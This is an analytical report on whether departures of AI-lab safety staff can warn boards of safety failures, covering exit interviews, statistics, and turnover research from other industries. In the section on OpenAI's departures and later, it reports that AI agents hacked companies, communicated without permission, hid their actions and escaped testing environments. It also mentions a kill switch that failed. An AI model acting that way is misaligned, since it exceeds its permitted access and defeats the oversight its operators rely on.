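Under agreements of this kind, a director can learn almost nothing from a leaver's silence. Suppose that half of a company's leavers have a serious complaint. If they are free to speak, 60% of those with a complaint make it public, and everyone else stays silent. A silent leaver then has a 29% chance of having a complaint. If an agreement reduces the 60% to 5%, that chance rises to 49%, almost the same as the 50% for all leavers.

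OpenAI's clause restricted public criticism, so people could still complain in an exit interview, but few would have wanted to antagonise an employer that could take away their shares. Removing the clause reduces this fear but may not end it, because a private company can still influence when former employees can sell their shares. The exit record should therefore state whether the person signed an agreement, what it forbids and how much money depends on it.

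The clause can't explain every silent departure in 2024. Of the eight people who resigned with no known public explanation, O'Keefe left before OpenAI dropped the clause and Weng left afterward. The other six left between mid-May and late August, so most of them probably also left after OpenAI dropped it.

Some people also complain internally and then leave quietly. Landymore reports that before Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI, he sent an internal message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI. A board could have asked for that message before outsiders knew about it.

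### Two explanations from late 2026

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft its safety framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His reason was unknown at first, and Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* could only quote a post from the previous month in which he wondered whether OpenAI was changing fast enough.

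The Atlantic then published Robinson's essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", as Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* reported. An analyst who classified his resignation before the essay appeared would have entered "no known statement", but after it the resignation plainly counted as a safety protest, even under the strict rule.

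Robinson considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that he decided against it because his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had little time for anything larger. His reasons include a lack of resources as well as disagreement over safety conduct. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, but this doesn't directly address his complaint about workload.

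Some of what Robinson described is easier to verify than a broken culture. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue AI agent. OpenAI's directors could ask for the incident report, and for records of how many people prepared each safety report and how long they had.

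Robinson hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention, and said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Playtech also reports that some people have accused researchers who resign publicly of taking part in a coordinated campaign, which the researchers deny. Hiring the firm doesn't make his claims less accurate, but he wrote the essay to persuade the public. A private interview might have produced dates and documents that would be out of place in a magazine.

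Shaya Zarkesh's opinion developed after he left, which raises a different problem. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left around late August 2026 and published his reasons on 26 November in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He wrote that he had resigned partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

 

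Zarkesh then spent three months talking to people at other laboratories, in AI safety and in the media, and became much surer of his doubts. He wrote that he had not fully appreciated his own motivated reasoning until he left. An interviewer would have heard different accounts from him in August and in November, and both could have been honest. In the November account, he argued that Anthropic's distrust of its rivals helps it justify racing them and makes it harder to cooperate on slowing down. He also credited the company with admitting outside evaluators and delaying a large training run.

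Zarkesh's letter belongs in the separate record of people from any team who give safety as a reason for leaving, because he did not work mainly on safety.

### Conducting the interviews

The interviewer should not report to any executive a departing employee might criticise. An outside lawyer or a specialist who reports to a board committee could conduct the interviews. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the company commissioned an investigation. The Washington Post found that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, as Transformer noted. Before starting, the interviewer should explain who will see the notes and what can't stay confidential. The company should also keep the interview separate from any discussion of shares or exit papers.

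Every leaver should get an invitation, including people the company has dismissed, and the interviewer should ask everyone the same questions in the same order:

1. What first made you think about leaving, and when?
2. What were your main reasons in the end?
3. Did the company take or ignore a risk in a way you objected to?
4. Whom did you tell, and what happened next?
5. Did your team have the people, computing power and authority it needed?
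6. Is anything, such as shares, a settlement or a reference, making it harder to answer?

Open questions come first in the exit interview because a direct question about risk may prompt people to mention a concern that had little to do with their decision to leave. If two people bring up safety themselves and three more mention it only when asked, the company should report "two unprompted, three prompted". It should also ask the same questions in the same words each year, since adding a question about safety could raise the count even if people's views haven't changed.

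A second interview should follow about six months later, when most people have settled into a new job and the board can still act on what they say. The interviewer should ask separately what the person thought when they left and what they think now. This would help distinguish a reason withheld at the first interview from a later change of mind like Zarkesh's. People who refused the first interview should get another chance.

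### Sorting the answers

Someone then has to sort the answers into the company's categories of reasons for leaving, and two people can read the same words differently. Sharma wrote in his farewell letter to Anthropic that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." One reader might file that under safety conduct, while another might find it too vague to classify and record only his wish to study poetry. Landymore thought the letter hinted at tension over safety, but also that Sharma's plans had little to do with the AI industry.

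Two coders should classify every interview independently, using written definitions with examples. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond chance. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of interviews on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

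Suppose two coders read 20 old interviews and mark whether each mentions a disagreement over safety conduct. Both say yes to six and no to ten, the first coder alone says yes to three, and the second alone says yes to one. They agree on 16 of 20, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. The first coder said yes to 45% of the interviews and the second to 35%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.45 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.65, or 0.515. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.515) ÷ (1 − 0.515), or 0.59, which is moderate by a common rule of thumb. The coders should discuss the four disputed interviews and tighten the definition before they classify new ones.

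Kappa is too unstable for a single year's interviews at most safety teams. If the coders disagree about one interview out of seven, kappa might be 0.72, and one more disagreement could reduce it to 0.42. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when a theme is rare. If each coder finds the theme in just one of 20 interviews, but not the same one, they agree on 90% of the interviews and kappa is slightly below zero. It is better to test the coders on a larger set of old interviews and public statements, and to tell the board how many of the current interviews they disagreed about.

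### Seven interviews from twelve leavers

Suppose 12 safety staff leave in a year, seven give exit interviews, and four of those seven mention a disagreement over safety conduct. Management could report this as 57%, but that figure leaves out the five who gave no interview.

| Assumption | People with the theme | Share of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five silent leavers had it | 4 | 33% |
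| The silent leavers resembled those interviewed | About 7 | 57% |
| All five silent leavers had it | 9 | 75% |
| All five had it, and the other three interviewees hid it | 12 | 100% |

If the seven answered truthfully, the share must be between 33% and 75%. These non-response bounds assume nothing about the leavers who did not respond. A conventional margin of error would be misleading because it assumes that those leavers were no different from the rest. The last row allows for interviewees who held something back. The lower limit of 33% could also be too high if someone gave safety as a respectable excuse.

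Seven out of 12 is a response rate of 58%, about what a large employer can achieve. *Healthcare workforce mobility and organisational turnover in Sweden, 2014–2024* (Berthelsen, Corin and colleagues, 2026) used the exit survey of a regional healthcare provider with more than 50,000 employees, which about 60% of leavers had answered. With a response rate of 60%, the bounds are 40 percentage points apart whether 12 people leave or 5,000.

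If 12 people leave a company and four of the seven who give exit interviews mention safety conduct, the true share who would mention it is between four and nine of the 12, or 33% to 75%. The company can narrow that range only by interviewing more of the people who left. If three of the remaining five agree to talk six months later and one of them mentions safety conduct, the total becomes five out of ten interviews, and the true share is between five and seven of the 12, or 42% to 58%.

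The bounds also prevent false conclusions about trends. Suppose that ten people left the year before, eight gave interviews and two mentioned safety conduct. The share of interviewees who mentioned it has risen from 25% to 57%, but the bounds for the earlier year, 20% and 40%, overlap with this year's 33% to 75%. The theme may have become more common, or the company may have interviewed a different mix of people.

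### When the board needs a case summary

Results from small groups can reveal what a particular person said. Suppose three of six interviewees had criticised a safety decision by the September report, and four of seven by the December report. Anyone who knows who the seventh interviewee was can tell that this person criticised the decision. Employers often withhold results for groups of fewer than five, but that rule fails if everyone in a larger group gives the same answer.

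König and colleagues mention randomised response, a method for asking sensitive questions. In one version, each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the researcher can estimate how many people would truthfully say yes. If four people in a group of seven would, the estimate could be one, three, five or seven. The method protects people well, but it is too imprecise to be useful for a group this small.

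For most safety teams, the board should receive a short written summary of what leavers said and what the company has checked, rather than percentages. Percentages become more useful when the company combines several years of interviews, particularly for recurring complaints such as a shortage of computing power.

A specific allegation should go to the board as an individual case, however many interviews there are. If one of 12 leavers says that a manager altered a test result, a table would show "safety conduct: 8%", and few directors would ask about it. A useful summary would name the test, give the date, state whether the original records support the allegation and list what nobody has yet examined. The interviewer should leave out personal details that the directors don't need and let the leaver correct the draft. If only one person could have known about the test, removing the leaver's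 name won't protect them, and the interviewer should tell them so before sending the summary.

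## Whether departures predict safety failures

An allegation from one departing employee can be worth investigating even if departures in general don't predict harm. But a departure rate is useful as a risk indicator only if it tends to rise before harm occurs, early enough for the board to act, and adds to what the board already knows.

### Prediction and cause

The second condition is easy to overlook. The table shows invented records of serious incidents in 200 quarters at several companies. These companies also count their overdue safety tests.

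| | Many departures | Few departures |
|---|---|---|
| Many overdue tests | 18 of 60 quarters (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Few overdue tests | 1 of 20 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| All quarters | 19 of 80 (24%) | 11 of 120 (9%) |

A serious incident is 2.6 times as likely in a quarter with many departures. But a board that already counts overdue tests gains nothing by counting departures too, because the percentages do not change across either of the first two rows.

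An indicator doesn't have to cause the harm it predicts. Healthcare Economist's *Is nursing home staff turnover a good quality metric* (2021) points out that a correlation is enough for judging a nursing home's quality. The cause matters once somebody tries to lower departures. A retention bonus reduces the risk if departures lead to failures because experienced people are gone, but if bad management causes both, the bonus mostly removes the warning. Healthcare Economist also objects to scoring homes on turnover, because a home that replaced a poor nurse with a good one would score worse even though its care had improved.

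### Nursing homes

American nursing homes provide some of the best evidence, because they submit daily payroll records and government inspectors visit them about once a year. *High Nursing Staff Turnover In Nursing Homes Offers Important Quality Information* (2021) used 492 million shifts to calculate how much of the nursing care at 15,645 homes turned over in a year. In homes with one star, the lowest official quality rating, the median was nearly 140%, and it fell with each extra star, UCLA Anderson Review reports. (A rate above 100% means that the average job changed hands more than once.)

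That pattern doesn't establish that turnover came first. Turnover was also highest in the poorest areas and in homes with the most patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, which pays homes less than Medicare does. A shortage of money could explain both the turnover and the poor care.

The turnover rate also depends heavily on its definition. Abt Global's *Association Between Staff Turnover and Nursing Home Quality* put average annual turnover among nursing staff at only about 46% across 13,631 homes. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* argues that the official measure misses a growing number of short-term workers. This omission may account for part of the gap.

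*Health Care Staff Turnover and Quality of Care at Nursing Homes* (2023) used a stronger design, comparing each of 13,826 homes with itself over time between April 2017 and December 2019. Lasting differences between homes, such as their location, therefore could not explain the result. The study measured turnover as the share of hours worked by people hired in the previous 90 days. When that share was ten percentage points higher in the two weeks before an inspection, inspectors issued 0.241 more citations for breaking the rules (95% interval 0.084 to 0.399), an increase of 4% over the average of 5.98.

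Here turnover came before the inspection, although some of the faults may have predated the new recruits. The analysis also controlled for the overall staffing level, so turnover added information beyond the staffing figure managers already had. But the measure counts arrivals, so a safety team that lost five people and replaced none would score zero.

The effect is also too small to be much use to a single home. For a home that averages six citations, the 4% increase from the extra turnover is about 0.24 citations. If citations varied only by chance, their standard deviation would be about 2.4, ten times as large. Researchers can detect the increase across thousands of homes, but the manager of one home would not notice it.

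Turnover may do more damage than these comparisons suggest. Akosa Antwi and Bowblis (2016), in *The Impact of Nurse Turnover on Quality of Care and Mortality*, studied 980 Californian nursing homes from 2005 to 2011, a period that included a deep recession. When local unemployment rises, nurses have fewer other jobs available, so fewer leave. If unemployment affects care only by changing turnover, researchers can use it to separate the effect of turnover from that of bad management. By this method, ten percentage points more turnover led to 2.2 more citations per inspection, an increase of 19%. An analysis that did not separate turnover from management gave an increase of 0.12 citations, or 1%. In the published version, Akosa Antwi and Bowblis (2018) lowered the estimate of 2.2 to 1.8.

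The assumption about unemployment is debatable. Homes can also choose from better applicants in a recession, which could improve care even if turnover stayed the same.

If the estimate is roughly right, turnover can be an important cause of bad care and still predict it poorly. A director who sees only the turnover rate can use only the weak 1% relationship, not the 19% one. One possible reason is that good managers sometimes raise turnover by dismissing poor staff, so the same rate can result from good or bad management.

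Who leaves also seems to matter. The Washington Workforce Training and Education Coordinating Board (2026) compared national figures from two successive years and found that quality measures worsened as turnover rose, most of all when those leaving were registered nurses, who have more training than other nursing staff. Turnover and quality changed over the same period, so the comparison does not establish which changed first.

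### Auditors and accountants

Auditing is closer to AI safety work, because auditors check other people's work and their mistakes may stay hidden for years. *Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality* (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2022) used the CVs of more than 106,000 auditors at the four largest firms. When an office lost more staff, its clients were more likely to correct accounts they had already published, and the office was more likely to give a wrong opinion on a client's internal controls. The effect came mainly from voluntary departures and was stronger when experienced auditors left.

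*Audit-Employee Turnover, Audit Delivery, and Auditor-Client Realignment* (2025), the study behind Richter's report of slower and less accurate audits, also found that audits cost more at offices with higher turnover. The data came from online job profiles at 20 large American firms between 2010 and 2017, according to the University at Buffalo (2025). A restatement usually comes well after the faulty audit, so in these studies the staff probably left before anyone discovered the error. Still, bad management at an office might cause both the departures and the poor audits.

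Dismissals may not indicate risk in the way voluntary departures do. IÉSEG's *Researchers study impact of audit employee turnover in a private company setting* describes research in which voluntary departures and abnormally high turnover were associated with worse audits. Dismissals were not, and may even have been associated with better ones. Audit firms presumably dismiss many people because their work is poor. That explanation hardly fits OpenAI's disputed dismissals of October 2026, because the company praised the work of the three people it dismissed.

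Hiring can also do harm. The University at Buffalo (2026) describes a study of accounting departments at more than 1,600 companies from 2008 to 2021, which tracked staff replacement, net departures and net hiring separately. Accounting Today's *Accounting staff departures can lead to financial turmoil* reports that an influx of inexperienced people contributed to less reliable accounts. An AI company that keeps nearly everyone but doubles its staff every year could have the same problem without it showing in the departure rate.

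Departures can also follow a failure. Shen (2018), in *Labor Market Outcomes of Restatements for Corporate Accountants*, studied companies that corrected their accounts between 2004 and 2014. After the corrections were announced, the companies' accountants left at a higher rate than their personnel staff, and the increase was greater among senior internal auditors. A chart of annual totals could make such departures look like a warning, since the failure and the exits might fall in the same year. A company testing its own data should therefore record both when each failure happened and when it became known.

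### The American audit regulator's attempt

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, tried to make audit firms publish staff retention. Its *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) contained rules for about 210 firms in eight areas, including workload, experience and retention. Each firm would have reported the share of its partners and managers who stayed through the year and the change in their headcount. The PCAOB wanted both figures because the retention rate shows whether a firm kept the "same people", while headcount shows only whether it kept the "same number of people".

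Audit firms had told the PCAOB's staff that unusually high turnover and less experienced staff may have contributed to a rise in faulty audits, and this was part of the case for the rules. The firms were not neutral, since a shortage of staff was a more comfortable explanation for them than bad supervision. Many of the largest firms already tracked retention, but the figures they published used no common definitions, so outsiders could not compare them.

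The PCAOB avoided the name "audit quality indicators" because no set of numbers captures everything that makes an audit good. It also acknowledged that a metric may correlate with existing signs of audit quality without giving investors new insight, which is the problem with the departures in the invented table.

The retention measure also didn't fit the research very well. The PCAOB first proposed separate figures for each audit but settled on firm-wide figures, whereas Ma and colleagues found that turnover in an individual office mattered even after controlling for firm-wide turnover. The measure also left out junior staff, although some of the studies the PCAOB cited found that turnover did the most harm among them.

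The rules never took effect. They needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which extended the comment period in January 2025. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025) records that the PCAOB withdrew them on 11 February. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, called the decision "the right one", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics*. The AICPA had warned that the rules would harm investors and have unintended consequences.

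The PCAOB's *Statement on the Firm and Engagement Metrics Adopting Release*, by one of its board members, had also questioned how hours of training could indicate audit quality when the research on training was mixed. The regulator said it would do more work on the rules, but Thomson Reuters' *In a win for audit firms, PCAOB withdraws transparency rules* called it unclear whether the PCAOB would issue a revised version in the next four years. The withdrawal left researchers without the standard figures they would have needed to test whether firms that lose more managers go on to produce worse audits.

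### Companies in general

*Employee Turnover and Firm Performance* (Li, Lourie and colleagues, 2022) examined whether turnover helps predict a company's later performance. Revelio Labs' piece of the same title reports that high turnover was associated with lower share returns and poor later financial performance. Revelio sells the workforce data that the study used, so it benefits from the finding.

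The result for share returns is more interesting for a board because share prices already reflect most of what investors know. If staff turnover predicted returns, it probably contained information investors had missed. Few companies publish their turnover, which would explain why investors missed it. But the study is about financial performance, which may improve for a while when a company cuts its safety tests short.

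Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013) combined many earlier studies in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*. Turnover had a correlation of −0.12 with quality and safety, which is weak but stronger than its correlation with most other measures of performance. At that strength, turnover would account for about 1.4% of the variation in quality and safety. If both are normally distributed, an organisation with above-average turnover has a 54% chance of below-average quality and safety, compared with 50% for one picked at random.

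These studies mostly concern the capacity lost when staff leave, and they make it plausible that losing experienced safety staff does some harm. None of them covers a group of a few dozen specialists whose departures might be a protest. They give little reason to expect that a board could predict a particular failure from a modest rise in the departure rate.

### OpenAI's departures and what came after

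OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Meyer reports, citing unnamed sources, that staff had only nine days to test its safety. Of the 22 people known to have left OpenAI's safety staff that year, six left before the launch and 16 after it, including three within three days.

The order of events is therefore only weak evidence that the departures were a warning. A board watching closely might have asked questions after the sixth departure, in April, but two of those six were dismissals for alleged leaking, and most of the departures came too late to warn anyone about GPT-4o. The departures and the shortened tests seem at least as likely to have had a shared cause, such as pressure to release products. According to Meyer, Mira Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. The rushed testing also doesn't show that harm occurred, since the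 model may have been safe anyway.

More serious failures came in the summer of 2026. KJZZ reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into companies, communicated with each other without permission and tried to hide what they had done. The worst case was the attack on Hugging Face. These failures alone do not show that the people who left in 2024 had seen them coming.

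A warning that has two years to come true can easily do so by chance. If a company had a 40% chance of a serious incident each year, regardless of who left, a warning made on a random date would be followed by at least one incident within two years 64% of the time. It would be followed by one within three months only 12% of the time, so an indicator that was usually right within three months would be much more impressive.

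Between the departures and the attack, OpenAI also hired many more people, reorganised its safety teams several times and gave its models far more freedom to act. Any of these changes could have contributed to the attack. It is also unclear whether the people who left would have prevented it. Several had belonged to Superalignment, whose work was quite different from securing the computers on which a company tests its agents. They might have changed the company's priorities if they had stayed, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

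The departures of 2026 are more clearly connected to the attack, but the influence runs mostly from the attack to the departures. KJZZ reports that the attack contributed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had helped investigate it. Annual totals would show a serious incident and notable departures at OpenAI in the same year, even though these dismissals came months after the attack and could not have predicted it.

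### Anthropic as a counterexample

Anthropic had the highest retention in SignalFire's data and by far the most arrivals per departure in Zeki's. Yet according to AP, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in the same summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

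Low turnover across a company therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure, though few people claim that it does. This doesn't settle whether departures of safety staff in particular predict anything. SignalFire and Zeki counted all employees or all researchers, so Anthropic's safety staff could have left faster than their colleagues without much effect on either figure.

The comparison with OpenAI can't show whether departures predict safety failures either. Both companies had an incident, so no difference between them could have predicted which would have one. Even if OpenAI had both lower retention and the worse incident, as the theory predicts, two companies would fit that pattern by chance half the time.

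In hindsight, it is easy to find a warning at Anthropic as well. Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026, months before the company announced a breach, but he wrote nothing specific about testing environments in his letter. Without that announcement, few people would now remember his departure as a false alarm. A fair test of whether departures predict safety failures has to count the departures that no incident followed.

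### When few people leave

A low departure rate can mislead a board more than a high one, because nobody investigates it. The simplest reason the rate can be low despite safety concerns is that staff are waiting for their shares to vest. In a hypothetical safety team of 40, 12 people think the company tests its models too hastily. In an ordinary year, four of them resign over it and two colleagues leave for other reasons, a departure rate of 15%. In the year before a large block of shares vests, only one person leaves and the others wait, so the rate is 2.5%. The rate jumps after the vesting date, but by then the company may already have released a badly tested model.

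The company can partly correct for this by looking separately at people with little left to vest. If three of the eight people in that group leave, along with one of the other 32, the overall departure rate is only 10%, but the rates for the two groups are 38% and 3%. With groups this small, the gap is only a reason to ask questions. People with little left to vest also tend to have been there longer and may be rich enough to retire.

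Fear can also keep people in their jobs, or at least keep them quiet. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak. "Raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next," Jasmine Wang wrote, as KJZZ reported. OpenAI denies that it dismisses people for raising concerns. If Wang is right, departures could rise or fall. Some people would leave a company where they could no longer object, while others would stay and say nothing until they had another job. In the second case, complaints and departures would both fall, and a board might mistake that for contentment.

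Loyalty is harder to detect, because loyal employees may stay at a company even if they think it is taking terrible risks. AP reports that Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible company. An employee who thinks it is careless may still stay because they believe its rivals are worse.

Very low turnover may be a bad sign in other industries too. Revelio Labs reports that it was also followed by poor performance, and suggests that such companies may struggle to adjust their workforce or may hold on to old ideas. These explanations are guesses about business performance, but they are a further reason not to aim for the lowest possible rate.

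When safety staff stay because they feel stuck, the company keeps their skills, but the board loses the warning that their departures would have given. Akosa Antwi and Bowblis estimated that nursing homes gave better care when a weak job market kept turnover down, and unvested shares may similarly keep experienced safety researchers at work. To get the warning as well, the board has to ask for it. An outside firm could put one anonymous question to the safety staff every six months: "If all your shares had vested today, would you still want to work here?"

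### What a real test would need

Testing whether safety departures predict failures would take records from several companies over several years. Each company would give a third party its frozen list of safety staff and the date and type of every exit, using the same definitions. The third party would also need to know how many people each company hired and how capable its models were, since both could affect the number of failures.

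Someone who hasn't seen the personnel data should record the failures, so that knowing about resignations can't influence what they count as an incident. Outside evaluators would be well placed to do this. In September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving these evaluators more access, KJZZ reports.

The analysts would then predict safety failures for each quarter twice, first using only what boards already see, such as overdue tests and earlier incidents, and then adding departures. If adding departures does not make the predictions more accurate for quarters that the analysts did not use to build them, departures add nothing. The analysts should also decide in advance how long after a departure a failure still counts as predicted.

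The greatest obstacle to testing whether departures predict safety failures is that serious incidents are rare. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of a serious incident in the year after few safety staff leave and a 40% chance in the year after many leave, and that both situations are equally common. Researchers would need about 164 company-years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With six frontier companies, collecting that much data would take about 27 years.

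Researchers could get an answer much faster by counting smaller lapses, such as a test that a team shortened or skipped, an alert that nobody read, or an agent that briefly gained access it should not have had. If companies average four such lapses in the year after few departures and eight in the year after many, 12 company-years of data would be enough, or two years from six companies. The real number would be higher, because lapses at one company probably come in clusters, as departures do. Researchers would also have to check that small lapses are correlated with serious incidents, since a company that reports many lapses may just be better at noticing its mistakes.

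## A board indicator, tested on 2024

Even with good data, it would take years to find out whether departures predict safety failures. A board can use departures sooner if a warning commits it only to asking questions, because a false alarm then takes only a few days' work. The board needs one page of figures each quarter and an agreement, made before anyone resigns, about what starts an inquiry and who conducts it.

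### The quarterly page

On 1 January, an invented company had 40 people on its list of safety staff, with 110 years of service between them. During the year, nine of them left, three moved to other work and the company hired 12 replacements, so average headcount stayed at about 40. The fourth-quarter page might contain these figures.

| Measure | Fourth quarter | Full year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
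| All departures | 4 | 9 (22.5%) | 4.8 expected in a year |
| Voluntary departures | 3 | 7 (17.5%) | 4 the year before |
| Regretted, by the manager's label | 1 | 4 (10%) | 3 the year before |
| Regretted, by the January list of critical people | 3 | 6 (15%) | 3 the year before |
| Relative departure rate | Too few to calculate | 1.9 (95% interval 0.9 to 3.8) | 1 means the same as other researchers |
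| Years of service lost | 18 | 31 | 110 on 1 January |
| Moves out of safety work | 1 | 3 | 1 the year before |
| Unfilled posts at the end | 6 | 6 | 2 a year earlier |
| Exit interviews | 2 of 4 leavers | 6 of 9 leavers | 4 of 5 the year before |
| Leavers who mentioned safety conduct | Not shown | 3 of 6 interviewed | Between 3 and 6 of all 9 |
| Single events | One dismissal; head of model testing resigned | Two dismissals; one head resigned | None the year before |

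The expected number comes from the company's other researchers, who had 48 departures in 400 person-years, or 0.12 per person-year. At that rate, 40 safety staff would have 4.8 departures a year. They actually had nine, or 0.225 per person-year, which is 1.9 times the other researchers' rate. To find the approximate 95% interval, the analyst divides and multiplies 1.9 by e^(1.96 × √(1/9 + 1/48)), or 2.04. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of safety departures, so a larger comparison group would narrow the interval only slightly.

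A director should start with the last row. The company dismissed a member of the safety staff and is losing its head of model testing, and both events deserve an inquiry whatever the other rows contain. The director should then compare the two rows on regretted departures. Managers classed only one of the quarter's four departures as regretted, although in January the company had named three of those people as critical to its safety work. The director should ask about the other two by name. The four leavers had an average of 4.5 years of service, compared with 2.75 for everyone on the January list, so the company lost more experience than the headcount suggests.

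The totals are less conclusive. A team that expects 4.8 departures a year will have nine or more in about 6% of years by chance, and the interval for the relative rate includes 1. The quarter's four departures are also below a threshold of five, so a director who looked only at the count would not have pursued the matter.

Once a year, the company should update the count of leavers who mentioned safety conduct. If it updated the count quarterly, the difference between two totals could reveal what one person said. It should not combine the rows into a single score, because somebody would have to choose the weights and a good hiring year could cancel out a dismissal.

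### Counts and single events

The count trigger is five departures of any kind within 90 days. That threshold suits a team of about 30, which rarely loses five people in a normal quarter. The company should check the count whenever someone gives notice, so that it doesn't miss a cluster that spans two quarters. If departures are independent, this rolling count gives a false alarm about once every five years, compared with once every 13 years for a count by calendar quarter. That rate is acceptable when the response is a round of interviews.

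Other events should start an inquiry without any statistics:

- The head of a safety team gives notice, moves to another job or stops doing the work.
- The company closes a safety team or merges it into another department.
- The company dismisses a member of the safety staff, or opens an investigation that could lead to dismissal.

The trigger should be the notice of departure or the start of the investigation, since the last day is often too late. On July 9, 2026, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that OpenAI had announced one of its top safety and policy executives would leave on July 24. A committee that acted on the announcement would have had 15 days to interview the executive, who still worked there and could point to documents. OpenAI's security team asked Korbak, Wang and Balesni to unlock their phones before the company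 dismissed them that October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the dismissals came a week after the request. A committee that heard about the investigation when it began could have asked to see the evidence before the company decided.

Anthropic has already tied a much larger consequence to a count of departures. Its seven co-founders are the initial members of a company that holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain members for 90 consecutive days, meaning that at least five have left, a 450-day transition begins, and the founders lose the share when it ends. The rule protects against a different danger from the loss of safety staff, but like the board indicator, it specifies a group, a number, a period and a consequence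 agreed in advance.

### What American companies must disclose

Public companies in the United States must report certain important events, including some departures, to the SEC on Form 8-K. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2004, most of these reports are due within four business days, so that investors get the news quickly. The rules also include a check on the reason a company gives for these departures.

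If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must briefly describe it. The company must give the director a copy of the disclosure no later than the day it files, and publish any letter the director writes in reply. For other resignations, it must disclose only the resignation and its date, as Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness* explains. A company that changes its auditor must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's reasons. If the auditor declines, the company should disclose that too, according to SEC staff.

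Staff guidance from the SEC (2017) also addresses two ways a company might avoid reporting a departure. A director's notice of departure counts even if it is spoken or conditional. If a company gives a chief operating officer's duties to other people, it must report a termination, even if the officer stays on with the same title. An AI company could apply the same rule to the heads of its safety teams. That rule would have covered Mądry's move from OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2024.

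Hewlett-Packard (HP) showed how a company can misclassify a disagreement. In May 2006 its board learned which director had leaked information to the press and voted to ask him to resign. Another director, Thomas Perkins, had objected strongly during the discussion, which lasted about 90 minutes, and he resigned on the spot. HP reported his resignation four days later without mentioning the disagreement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), HP had concluded, with advice from its lawyers, that Perkins disagreed only with the chairman and not with the company. The SEC found that a dispute over how the board handled the leak concerned HP's policies, so HP should have disclosed it to investors.

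Perkins had contributed to the mistake. Fortune's *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe* (2007) recounts a conversation in which the lawyer Larry Sonsini asked Perkins whether his dispute was with the company. "No. It's between me and Pattie," Perkins replied, referring to the chairman, Patricia Dunn. He asked HP to say only that he had resigned. HP disclosed more in September, after Perkins and SEC staff began questioning the first report. HP settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings, and the order included no fine.

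A safety researcher could easily describe a dispute over testing as a quarrel with one manager, and the manager would have an incentive to agree. The Form 8-K rules make that description more tempting, because a company that finds no disagreement does not have to disclose the reason for a departure. An AI company should therefore record a reason for every safety departure and show it to the person leaving.

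The Form 8-K rules on resignations apply only to directors and certain senior officers, so they don't require a company to report that a safety researcher resigned over a broken policy. Form 8-K disclosures are also meant for investors, whereas an AI company's directors need the same information confidentially.

### What happens after a trigger

The head of personnel should compile the quarterly page, because the personnel department has the records. Internal audit should check the staff list and the departures against payroll. The chair of the board's safety committee and the chief executive should receive the page at the same time, and the chief executive may add comments but not change the figures.

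| Time after the trigger | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Four business days | Head of personnel | Sends the committee chair and the leaver the company's written account of the departure |
| Two weeks | A lawyer or interviewer who works for the committee | Interviews the leaver and several colleagues without management present |
| Two weeks | The committee | Questions management, compares the accounts and records a decision |
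| Three months | Internal audit | Checks whether management has done what it promised |

The leaver can correct the company's account or attach a reply. If they refuse to do either, the committee should record that. The company should also confirm in writing that no exit agreement prevents anyone from speaking to the committee.

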